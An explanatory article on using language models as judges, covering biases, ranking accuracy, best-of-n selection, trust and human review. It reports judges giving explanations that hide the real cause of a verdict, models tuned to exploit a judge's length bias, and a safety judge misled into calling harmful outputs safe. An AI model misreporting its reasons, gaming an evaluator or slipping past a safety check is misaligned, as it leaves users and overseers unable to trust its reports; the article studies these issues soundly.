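A judge from a different developer isn't necessarily independent of the chatbots it compares. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly favoured each other's captions. They couldn't tell why, because the companies don't publish enough about their training data. An outside judge may also have generated some of one chatbot's training data, and preference leakage could then bias the judge towards that chatbot. Combining several judges can dilute any one judge's preferences,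 but not a preference they all share.

Using an outside judge doesn't help if that judge is bad at the task. When Qwen2.5-32B's own answer was the worse one, the model still picked it 22% of the time, and about half of that was self-preference. An unrelated judge that chose at random would have no self-preference but would pick the worse answer 50% of the time.

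## Do judges pick the systems and outputs that users would pick?

If the lamp shop owner wants one chatbot for all future complaints, the judge only has to rank the better chatbot higher overall, even if it gets some emails wrong. Whether it does depends less on how many mistakes it makes than on whether those mistakes favour one chatbot.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose the owner compares two chatbots on 1,000 old complaints, and chatbot 1 really wrote the better reply to 600 of them. A careless judge picks the worse reply 30% of the time, whichever chatbot wrote it. Chatbot 1 wins 420 of the 600 comparisons it deserves to win and 120 of the other 400, which makes 540. It still leads, though by less than it should. If q is the win rate a chatbot deserves and a is the probability that the judge is right,

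expected win rate = 0.5 + (2a − 1) × (q − 0.5)

With a = 0.7 and q = 0.6, this gives 0.54. Random mistakes shrink the better chatbot's lead, but they can't reverse it on average as long as a is above 0.5. Chance can still reverse it in a small test. This judge would put the better chatbot ahead about 80% of the time with 100 complaints, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000.

A more careful judge might make only 150 mistakes in 1,000, all of them in favour of chatbot 2, which writes numbered lists. Chatbot 1 would then win 450 comparisons and lose 550, so this judge would recommend the wrong chatbot even though it is right on 85% of the emails, compared with 70% for the careless judge. Adding more complaints would only make the wrong result look more certain.

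Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue in *JuStRank* that researchers should test judges on how they rank systems as well as on how they judge single answers. They tested 48 judge set-ups and found that doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at the other.

### AlpacaEval and its length adjustment

Researchers have mostly checked judges' rankings against human votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. One of the first rankings they checked was AlpacaEval, which uses the same 805 instructions as AlpacaFarm. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that a model's answer is better than a baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

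By early 2024, AlpacaEval's ranking correlated at 0.94 with Arena's but was easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on that instruction.

Their adjustment estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It starts with a formula that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction:

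P(model wins) = σ(model + length + instruction)

As in the earlier formula for a judge's weights, σ turns a total into a probability. The three terms are

- model = θₘ − θ_b, the difference in general quality between the model and the baseline
- length = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)
- instruction = (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ, where γ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline and the ψs are how much that matters to each model

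The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from added length.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for every instruction, using the verdicts on all models. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each instruction and average the results.

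Suppose that, for one instruction, the model term is −0.5, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is +0.1. The total is +0.2, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

The adjustment made the scores much less sensitive to instructions about length:

| Model | Ordinary win rate: concise / standard / detailed | Adjusted win rate: concise / standard / detailed |
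|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

Adjusting for answer length raised the correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards. With so few models, the rise could be chance (p = 0.07). As with formatting, the adjustment can overcorrect if a model's longer answers really are better.

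The 0.98 correlation didn't hold for other sets of models. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.30 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena, and 0.92 between its own benchmark and Arena. Both figures come from comparing ten models, so a few misplaced models can change them a lot.

### Arena-Hard

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built the Arena-Hard benchmark to separate strong models more clearly, and describe it in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They sorted 200,000 questions from Arena users into 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate the questions on qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 demanding ones. A judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, seeing each pair in both orders. Testing a model costs about $20.

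The benchmark is known for a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, but that figure applies only after adjusting both the judge's verdicts and the human votes for length and formatting. Without the adjustment, the correlation with Arena's English ranking was 93.2% over 20 models. It also depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined | 96.5% |
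| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.5% |

### Five judges in November 2026

These benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest because both the judges and the models they ranked are long out of date. They also compared judges with people who were assessing answers to different questions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided this problem by having five judges evaluate 4,000 pairs of answers that Arena users had already voted on. The answers came from nine 2025 systems.

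They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine systems form 36 pairs. A tau of 1 means that the judge and the voters ordered every pair the same way, while two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 18 pairs. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa on single verdicts | Tau | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
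|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

"Wrong" here means only that a judge disagreed with the voter. Agreement on single verdicts was low for every judge, partly because each pair had only one person's vote, and partly because judges could call ties while every voter in this sample had picked a winner. Flash-Lite and Haiku still ranked the systems almost as people did, as we would expect if most of their disagreements with voters were random.

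People clearly preferred one system in 23 of the pairs that Han and Kim tested. Flash-Lite and Haiku reliably picked that system in 22 of them after only 25 verdicts, whereas eight of the 23 pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Even with up to 100 verdicts on each pair, Opus 5.5 never settled on the voters' choice in eight pairs, and Luna never did in 16.

Systematic preferences probably explain much of this. The voters ranked the three Anthropic systems last. Luna scored those systems about 25 points out of 100 higher than the voters did on average, which was enough to reorder the ranking. Haiku and Flash-Lite scored them about 10 points lower than the voters did and favoured systems from Google and OpenAI, which held the voters' top four places. This widened the gaps in the voters' ranking instead of disrupting it. Haiku and Flash-Lite may have a bias that happened to match the voters'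 preferences, or their verdicts may only have been less noisy than single votes, which would widen the same gaps. On another set of systems, a biased judge could produce a very different ranking from one that was only less noisy.

Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model. Han and Kim also suggest, without testing it, that larger models such as Opus 5.5 may agree less with voters because these models give more weight to correctness.

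#### Asking a second judge

Someone without human votes might check a ranking by repeating it with another company's judge. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one both got wrong, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Luna reached a definite result on 14 of the pairs, and only seven of those results matched the voters. Keeping only the results that Haiku agreed with removed most of Luna's errors, but left results for only eight pairs.

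Creative work seems to be harder for judges. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that judges' rankings of models typically correlated with human panels' rankings at 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often changed the order of the models. It advises against using judges to rank models at all.

#### The top of the list

A judge's ranking of systems can correlate strongly with people's ranking and still be wrong about which system is best. If a judge swaps the best two of ten systems and ranks the rest correctly, Kendall's tau is still 0.96. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises this problem for search engines and cites evidence that model judges don't reliably identify the best systems, even when their rankings correlate strongly with people's.

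In early September 2026, the top ten text models on Arena were within about 15 points of each other, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, so a judge that favoured one model's style in just a few comparisons out of a hundred could reorder the top ten.

### Whose preferences do Arena votes represent?

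Arena's voters chose to visit a free website, so they aren't a random sample of the public, of chatbot users or of people with any particular job. Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Most conversations evidently end without a vote, so the ranking depends on which users vote and what they ask.

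Most Arena voters also don't bear the consequences of a bad answer. Someone comparing two replies about a lamp broken in delivery doesn't lose money if the courier refuses to pay. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and note that its voters may focus on surface features instead of factual accuracy. In July 2026, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account.

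Individual taste can also affect the votes a lot. Han and Kim describe an analysis by Arena's team, published in September 2026, in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of answers. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the voters who disagreed may have chosen carelessly, and others may have wanted something that none of the models favored.

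### Choosing the best of several outputs

Instead of ranking chatbots, the owner might have one chatbot write 16 replies to the same complaint and send the customer the one a judge scores highest. This is called best-of-n selection, with n = 16 here. Each choice depends on a single set of scores, so the judge's mistakes can't average out.

Suppose the judge's scores and the replies' value to the owner both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and their correlation r is 0.6. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, we can write

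value = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise

The noise is everything the owner cares about that the score misses. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The noise in the winning reply averages zero because the judge didn't select for it, so the owner's expected gain is 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06.

| Number of replies | Score of the winner | Gain for the owner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
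| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Adding more replies still helps the owner, but the judge's score overstates the benefit more and more. With 16 replies, a perfect judge would have gained the owner 1.77, so this judge captures 60% of the possible gain. With normal distributions, that share always equals the correlation.

#### The correlation that matters

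The correlation in this formula has to be measured across replies to the same complaint. Studies usually report a correlation over all prompts together, which can be much higher. A judge might give high scores to every reply about a simple refund and low scores to every reply about a lawsuit. If people do the same, the overall correlation will be high, but that doesn't help the owner choose between two replies about the lawsuit.

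In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers from Llama models, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved 21% of the possible gain over choosing at random. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

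Five other judges scored a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all prompts | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the simple formula predicts. The best judge was very useful, and the worst barely helped. But the reference labels were scores stored with an earlier dataset, and Landesberg acknowledges that they are only a proxy for quality. A judge could recover these labels well and still pick outputs that please users less than the labels suggest.

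Easy comparisons inflate the overall correlation, just as they inflate agreement. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart.

#### Breaking ties

Much of GPT-5's difficulty came from coarse scoring. It used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time, and the choice between them was then random. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. The sample included 500 very easy pairs, which inflated both results. But comparing every pair did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget.

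A small pilot most closely matched the owner's situation because one model wrote all the candidate answers. Over 24 prompts, the judge's overall correlation with GPT-5.2's labels was 0.70, but its choices captured only 2% of the possible gain. The 2% figure could be very different with more prompts. Still, several drafts from one chatbot may be so alike that the judge has little basis for choosing between them.

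### Tuning outputs to the judge

With best-of-n selection, the judge can only choose from replies the chatbot would have written anyway, whereas tuning changes what the chatbot writes. For example, the owner might keep rewriting the prompt until the judge's scores go up, or a developer might train a model on a judge's verdicts.

This can weaken the link between score and value. Among ordinary emails, longer ones may be more thorough, so a judge that favours length often picks a good email. But it's easier to make an email longer than to make it more thorough. Once tuning has made every email long, length no longer indicates thoroughness, and the owner's earlier correlation of 0.6 no longer applies. If it falls to 0.2, picking the highest-scoring of 16 emails raises value to the owner by only 0.35 standard deviations, while the judge's score still rises by 1.77. Tuning can even make the emails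 worse if customers have to read three extra paragraphs to find out when their new shade will arrive.

AlpacaEval's history fits this account. Its developers didn't adjust for length at first because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they examined. Dubois and colleagues write that its later use as a leaderboard showed that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't work on people. When they adjusted for length, the models that fell furthest were open models trained on preference data, while a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote shorter answers, rose 20 places. They consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the length bias, but it isn't proof, because training on human preferences can also make answers longer.

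Li and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 70B's Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5 just by prompting it for more detailed answers. The advantage disappeared when they adjusted for length and formatting, with the detailed version scoring 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

Outputs without any real content have won on leaderboards that use model judges, so a higher score from a judge is weak evidence that people will like a tuned model more. When critics of Arena's leaderboard cited a gain on Arena-Hard, Arena replied that a test with 500 prompts, a model judge and no human labels doesn't represent its human votes. Some of Arena's founders had helped create Arena-Hard to predict those votes.

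### Do judge scores predict what users do?

Votes and labels record what people say about an output, but a company usually wants to know whether people will use it. A direct test would randomly assign users to versions of a product with different judge scores, then check whether the higher-scoring versions led to better ratings, more accepted suggestions or more repeat use. Little evidence of this kind has been published. Several controlled trials come close, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

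In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a video service used a judge to check short texts explaining why it recommended a title. In a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, showing approved explanations rather than none increased viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2% and sessions in which people found something to watch by 0.3%. The trial therefore shows that approved explanations were slightly better than none, but not that higher-scoring explanations were better than lower-scoring ones. The paper calls good judge scores necessary but not sufficient for helping users.

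*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) tested a model's choices more directly, in a randomized trial in April and May 2026. Some users of a property search assistant saw listings in an order chosen by a language model, and others saw the search system's usual order. Users who saw the model's order engaged more and scheduled more visits, though responses took 4.2 seconds longer on average. This is good evidence that a model's ranking can serve users better than an existing one. But the model ranked homes rather than another model's outputs, and a better search system might have achieved the same.

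*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examines whether models can predict the results of such trials by comparing two designs of a web page and picking the one that will do better with real visitors. In most published tests of this kind, the changed page won, so always picking it is right about 75–85% of the time. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and got mostly negative results. Having the judge answer only when it is confident looked promising, but a test on new data was inconclusive.

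Models can also simulate users. *AgentA/B* (2025) had 1,000 simulated shoppers use a shopping website and compared them with 2 million people in a parallel trial. The simulated shoppers bought things at a similar rate but searched less and looked at fewer products. This result provides little evidence about judges, because the simulated shoppers weren't scoring outputs, and matching an average purchase rate is much easier than predicting which of two designs people will prefer.

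## Why do people trust a model's verdict?

People can use a model as a judge without trusting it. The lamp shop owner might have a chatbot compare 1,000 pairs of emails because reading them would take a week, and still suspect that many of the verdicts are wrong. An owner with these doubts will probably look at some of the emails, which an owner who trusted the chatbot would have little reason to do.

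Some people use verdicts they doubt. In *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten practitioners reviewed a model judge's scores for short horror stories and advertisements. Seven used the scores to decide which outputs to read, often picking those with 0% or 100%, whether or not they trusted the judge. The growing use of model judges is therefore weak evidence that people trust them.

### Four assumptions

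In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how widely cited papers justify using model judges. They found four recurring assumptions and object to each:

| Assumption | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Judges can stand in for people | The human ratings that researchers compare them with may be poor measures |
| Judges are capable evaluators | They may apply their own criteria, and a plausible explanation doesn't prove a verdict right |
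| Judging can scale up | Using models in both training and testing can inflate the results |
| Judging is cheap | The price leaves out costs to crowd workers, the environment and society |

Low cost and scale are reasons to use a model as a judge, but only the claims that it matches human judgment and evaluates well are reasons to trust its verdict. The review wasn't exhaustive, so it can't show how common each assumption is.

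Chehbouni and colleagues accept that language model judges are generally cheaper than people. They compare the enthusiasm for these judges to the early enthusiasm for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers hire crowd workers for small tasks. Researchers also praised Mechanical Turk as cheap and scalable, but later studies found that its data quality had declined and criticized its very low wages.

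A judge's mistakes are harder to notice at scale because nobody reads most of the outputs. For example, companies use judges to block harmful content, but Chehbouni and colleagues cite a test in which small changes to harmful outputs led a safety judge to classify up to 100% of them as safe.

#### The SummEval example

Their main example of a weak comparison between model judges and people is SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries. Its annotators looked at five summaries of an article together and rated each from 1 to 5. Three papers that tested judges on these ratings gave the judges summaries alone or in pairs, and some used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. The one paper that gave its judge the annotators' definition of fluency also told it that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

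The models and the people were given different instructions, so they were doing different tasks, yet researchers used their agreement as evidence that models could replace people. This doesn't show that the models were bad judges, since different instructions would more likely lower agreement than raise it. But a model that matches people's fluency ratings without being told what they meant by fluency may be rating general quality instead.

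#### Are judges good enough anyway?

People who find model judges good enough can accept most of these objections. Human evaluation also suffers from faulty ratings, and the realistic alternative to a model judge is often a hurried crowd worker or no check at all. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves quote a paper by Gilardi and colleagues suggesting that ChatGPT may already be better than crowd workers at labelling text. Nakamura and colleagues found support for this in political science, where their models agreed with the researchers more often than crowd workers did.

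A judge also doesn't need to be right every time to be useful. If the owner has time to read only 50 of 1,000 emails, a judge that picks out likely mistakes just has to find more of them than a random 50 would contain. Chehbouni and colleagues say that validity depends on the context, so general weaknesses can't show that a judge fails at a particular task, such as comparing a short answer with a known correct one.

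This reply is convincing for narrow tasks on which someone has tested the judge. It's much weaker when the model is asked to pick the best email, because success at labelling political texts doesn't show that a model knows what the user wants. Chehbouni and colleagues don't reject judges altogether, and think well-designed ones could allow longer and more realistic evaluations and spare people from reading traumatic material.

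### What practitioners give as reasons

The best-known evidence for trusting model judges is that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, excluding ties. Practitioners who explain why they trust a judge tend to give reasons closer to their own work.

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 practitioners at one company to write criteria for a judge and revise them until they were satisfied. The practitioners evaluated emails, article summaries and a staff chatbot's answers, doing each task once with direct scoring and once with pairwise comparison. They ran 131 evaluations and rated their trust in the judge after each task.

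The median trust rating was 4 out of 5, with no significant difference between tasks or between the two formats. People with high trust said that the verdicts matched their own, that their past experiences with the model had been good, or that the explanations made sense. One found that the judge applied their criterion more accurately than they did. People with low trust often felt that the judge used its own criteria instead of theirs.

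People have good reason to trust a verdict that matches their own opinion if they formed that opinion first. In this study, participants saw the judge's verdict before recording whether they agreed, so it may have influenced them. Good experience with a model as a chatbot is a weaker reason to trust its verdicts, because a model can be much better at doing a task than at judging it, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on JudgeBench's coding problems.

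Some participants kept their criteria very general and asked only for the "best" summary. Ashktorab and colleagues interpret this as trust in the judge's standard. These participants may also have been saving effort, since one participant found comparisons easier to set up when the quality of a summary was hard to define.

#### Warnings about bias

People may also trust a judge because their software doesn't show them the judge's mistakes. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, many evaluation tools don't show users problems such as position bias. Their own tool checks for it and shows a warning if the verdict changes with the order of the outputs.

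This happened in 35% of the evaluations. Participants found the feature more helpful when it detected a problem, and one participant simplified their criteria in response. But everyone had the warnings, so the study can't show whether people would have trusted the judge more without them.

### Do explanations deserve trust?

A measure has face validity if its results look plausible. Chehbouni and colleagues consider face validity a particular problem with language models, because their outputs often look coherent and plausible even when wrong. Several studies found that having a judge write an explanation can bring its scores closer to people's. But Chehbouni and colleagues point out that these studies didn't test whether the explanations gave the real reasons for the verdict.

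Suppose a judge picks draft B of the lamp email because it's longer, but its stated reason is that B is more thorough and sympathetic. The owner can check B and confirm that it is both. The explanation would still be misleading, because the judge might have picked B even if the extra text had been useless.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested whether irrelevant labels affect verdicts. Both judge models favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950. They also preferred answers attributed to a human over those attributed to a language model, and rated answers attributed to an unknown source lowest. Swapping the labels could reverse a verdict, but the judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels' influence, so a user who read only the explanations would have had little chance of noticing the bias.

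Even an unfaithful explanation can expose a mistake. If the judge praises draft B for its clear 14-day deadline, the owner learns that the judge didn't have the shop's actual deadline of 30 days. Participants in *EvalAssist* used explanations to find criteria that needed to be more specific. On a five-point scale, they rated explanations 0.73 points more helpful for direct scoring than for comparisons, perhaps partly because the tool made explanations easier to find when scoring.

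An explanation is therefore more useful for finding reasons to reject a verdict than for confirming it.

### Do scores deserve trust?

A model's scores look trustworthy when they hardly change on a second run or when a different model does the judging. But the scores can agree because the same bias affects every run, or because the models share a bias.

In a recent example, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* used three model judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to score how comprehensive models' legal reasoning was. The judges' agreement with one another was 0.41 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.09 among three human annotators. But each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33.

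The paper warns against replacing people with a judge on this evidence, but the human scores were so noisy that even a perfect judge would have matched them poorly. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average is √0.23, or about 0.48. A correlation of 0.33 looks better by that standard. These results don't show how good the judges were, but they do show that judges can agree with each other much more than people do, without clear evidence that they are right.

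#### One number or many details

A single score can look more objective than it is because users can't see the choices behind it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that explains the immune system to a young child and describes cells "shooting their special microscopic guns". The description is lively, but war imagery may be wrong for the child's age. A user who sees only a middling score for age appropriateness can't tell which part of the explanation caused it.

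One study compared two ways of showing the same judge's evaluations. One display gave each output an overall score and a written justification. The other split each output into fragments, described what each fragment did and marked it as good or bad. Ten practitioners each used both displays, with 100 outputs and 15 minutes to list problems in the outputs and in the judge's evaluations.

People found 48% more problems with the judge's evaluations when they saw fragments than when they saw overall scores (an average of 3.4 versus 2.3). One participant said fragments hadn't increased their trust but had made it "easier to verify". With overall scores, the same person moved on whenever an output scored 100% and the summary seemed to make sense.

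Other participants, by contrast, couldn't tell how far to trust the overall scores, so they often ignored the judge completely and read the outputs themselves. One didn't look at the justifications. Trust that doesn't match how good the judge is can therefore lead people to reject useful verdicts as well as accept bad ones. In this study, the participants who ignored the judge also lost the time it was supposed to save them.

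The experiment was small and had no list of the judge's real mistakes, so some of the extra problems may have been differences of taste. Fragments made it harder to see an output's overall structure and didn't help people find more problems in the outputs themselves. The study also doesn't show whether people trust numbers more than words, because the overall scores came with written justifications.

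### The paper that had GPT-4 ace MIT

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, June 2023) reported a perfect score for GPT-4 on 288 questions from MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The questions came from a collection of 4,550, and none of the 288 involved images. The score depended on GPT-4's own grading, which compared its answers with the solutions.

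Any question that didn't receive 5 out of 5 went on to another kind of prompt. The share of questions that counted as solved rose at every step:

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 90% |
| With similar solved questions as examples | 93% |
| With step-by-step reasoning as well | 95% |
| With criticism of its own answer as well | 97% |
| With prompts to answer as various experts as well | 100% |

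The result spread quickly on social media. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT students, write that they were excited at first. They became sceptical of the method within an hour of starting to look into it, and after two hours they doubted the questions too.

Wccftech (2023) reports that the students found ten questions that nobody could have solved from the information given. A perfect score on these questions meant that either the grading was wrong or the answers had leaked into the prompts. The students found that some solved examples were nearly the same as the question and gave away its answer, and that errors in the code garbled some prompts.

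The retries were also a problem, because the program used the recorded solutions to determine when GPT-4 should try again. This was like letting a student keep resubmitting an exam while a teacher marked which answers were still wrong. Even with perfect grading, GPT-4's final score wouldn't have been comparable to a student's.

Retries can also raise the score without any real improvement, because each one gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 questions and never solves the other 40, and the judge accepts all correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. After one attempt, the score is 60 + 12 = 72. If the judge's mistakes are independent, only 40 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 7 questions will have had every answer rejected after five attempts, so the score rises to 93 even though the model still solves only 60.

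The students also ran GPT-4 again without examples or retries and had people grade the answers. Of the first 96, about 58% were correct, 32% were wrong and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Even if the rest were all counted as correct, the total would be 68%, well below the 90% in the paper.

Analytics India Magazine's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* lists GPT-4's grading of its own answers as one of the faults. But self-grading may not explain most of the gap, because the students found faults in the original code and then had GPT-4 write new answers. The human grades were also preliminary. The grader had the solutions, so this wasn't simply a model favoring its own work.

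On June 24, three of the paper's co-authors, all MIT professors, released a statement that ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." They objected that another co-author, Iddo Drori, had posted the paper without the consent of many of the others and even though he knew of problems. Drori withdrew the paper the same day, citing a lack of permission to release the data.

The case is weak evidence of what models can do now. An August report by a committee at MIT (2026) says that AI can already do many of the problems and assignments in the university's classes. The faults in the 2023 evaluation would inflate a capable model's score too, although the inflation would be harder to notice if the true score were already near 100%.

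### Does seeing a verdict change people's minds?

People often rely on their own review to catch a judge's mistakes, but this works less well if the verdict influences them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person who gets an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of the review. The warning draws on earlier research into AI advice in general.

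*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested something close to a model judge by having people rate sentences with help from a model that had rated the same ones. On sentences the model had got wrong, people who saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning did worse than people who had no help. Showing people two opposing judgments in a debate seemed to reduce this effect.

#### Evidence from suggested labels

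Two other experiments involved suggested labels for texts instead of verdicts on a model's outputs. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labeled themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs in community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, and others worked without suggestions.

The suggestions strongly changed workers' labels and generally made the workers more confident, but didn't save time. In the main set of conversations, workers took about 54 seconds per text without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about the suggestions. If reviewing a judge's verdicts also saves no time, a team that wants to save money has a reason to skip the review.

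A model's suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators chose the same labels as the model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions.

Neither experiment shows whether the labels got better. A text can have several reasonable labels, so people may have noticed good ones they would otherwise have missed. But Schroeder and colleagues found that the models scored significantly higher when tested against the influenced labels.

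The same could happen when people test a model judge. Suppose the owner and the judge would agree on 66 of 100 pairs of emails if they judged independently. If the owner sees the judge's verdicts first and adopts them for a third of the other 34 pairs, agreement rises to 77%, though the judge is no better. The owner may then trust the judge more because of agreement that its verdicts helped produce.

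#### When does the influence help?

Whether a verdict makes people more accurate depends on how often it is right and how strongly they follow it:

change in accuracy = c × gain − (1 − c) × loss

Here c is the share of cases the judge gets right, gain is how much its verdict raises people's accuracy in those cases, and loss is how much it lowers their accuracy in the others. Suppose a correct verdict raises people's accuracy by 15 points and an incorrect one lowers it by 30. A judge that is right 80% of the time raises their accuracy by 6 points overall (0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30), but one that is right 60% of the time lowers it by 3.

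*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured both effects on 122 questions about which a model was unsure, 46 of which it had answered correctly and 76 incorrectly. On the questions the model got right, participants who saw its two most likely answers were 17.4 points more accurate than people who had no help. On the questions it got wrong, they were 5.3 points more accurate, which could be chance. Across all 122 questions, the gain was about 10 points, even though the model got most of them wrong.

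The paper is less positive about this help, because people who saw the model's outputs still adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The gain also may not carry over to an ordinary model judge, because two candidate answers leave more of the decision to the person than a single verdict with a persuasive explanation does.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure when the owner is choosing by taste. An owner who switches from draft A to draft B after reading the judge's reasons may have noticed something useful, or may have given up a style that regular customers expect. These experiments can't show which happened.

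## How can users check a judge on their own task?

Published tests can help users choose a judge, but the judge's error rates also depend on the users' prompt, their outputs and what they want. To check a judge on their own task, users need human labels, which are people's verdicts on some of the outputs the judge evaluates.

Suppose a retailer's support team uses version A of an assistant and is considering a new version B. Both versions answer the same 4,000 customer questions, and a model judge compares each pair of replies, with no ties allowed. It prefers A's reply 53% of the time. With 4,000 verdicts, chance could shift that result by about 1.5 percentage points either way. A's lead is larger than that, but the margin doesn't include the judge's own mistakes, so A may not be the safer choice.

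### Collecting human labels

The labels should come from the people whose standard the judge is meant to follow. Customers can say which reply they prefer, but they often can't tell whether it states the returns policy correctly. The team cares most about correct, usable answers, so it asks three experienced support workers, Ana, Ben and Carla. The developers of version B would be a poor choice because they might recognise its replies and want it to win.

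The three workers get the same written instructions as the judge, but don't see its verdicts or which version produced each reply. They label a practice batch first and settle their rules, because people's criteria tend to drift as they see more outputs.

Google's guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, on Chrome for Developers, recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples for aligning a judge with people. That is enough to find obvious faults in the judge's prompt. But once the team has rewritten the prompt to fix mistakes on these examples, the judge will do better on them than on new ones, so the team needs a separate set of human-rated examples to test it.

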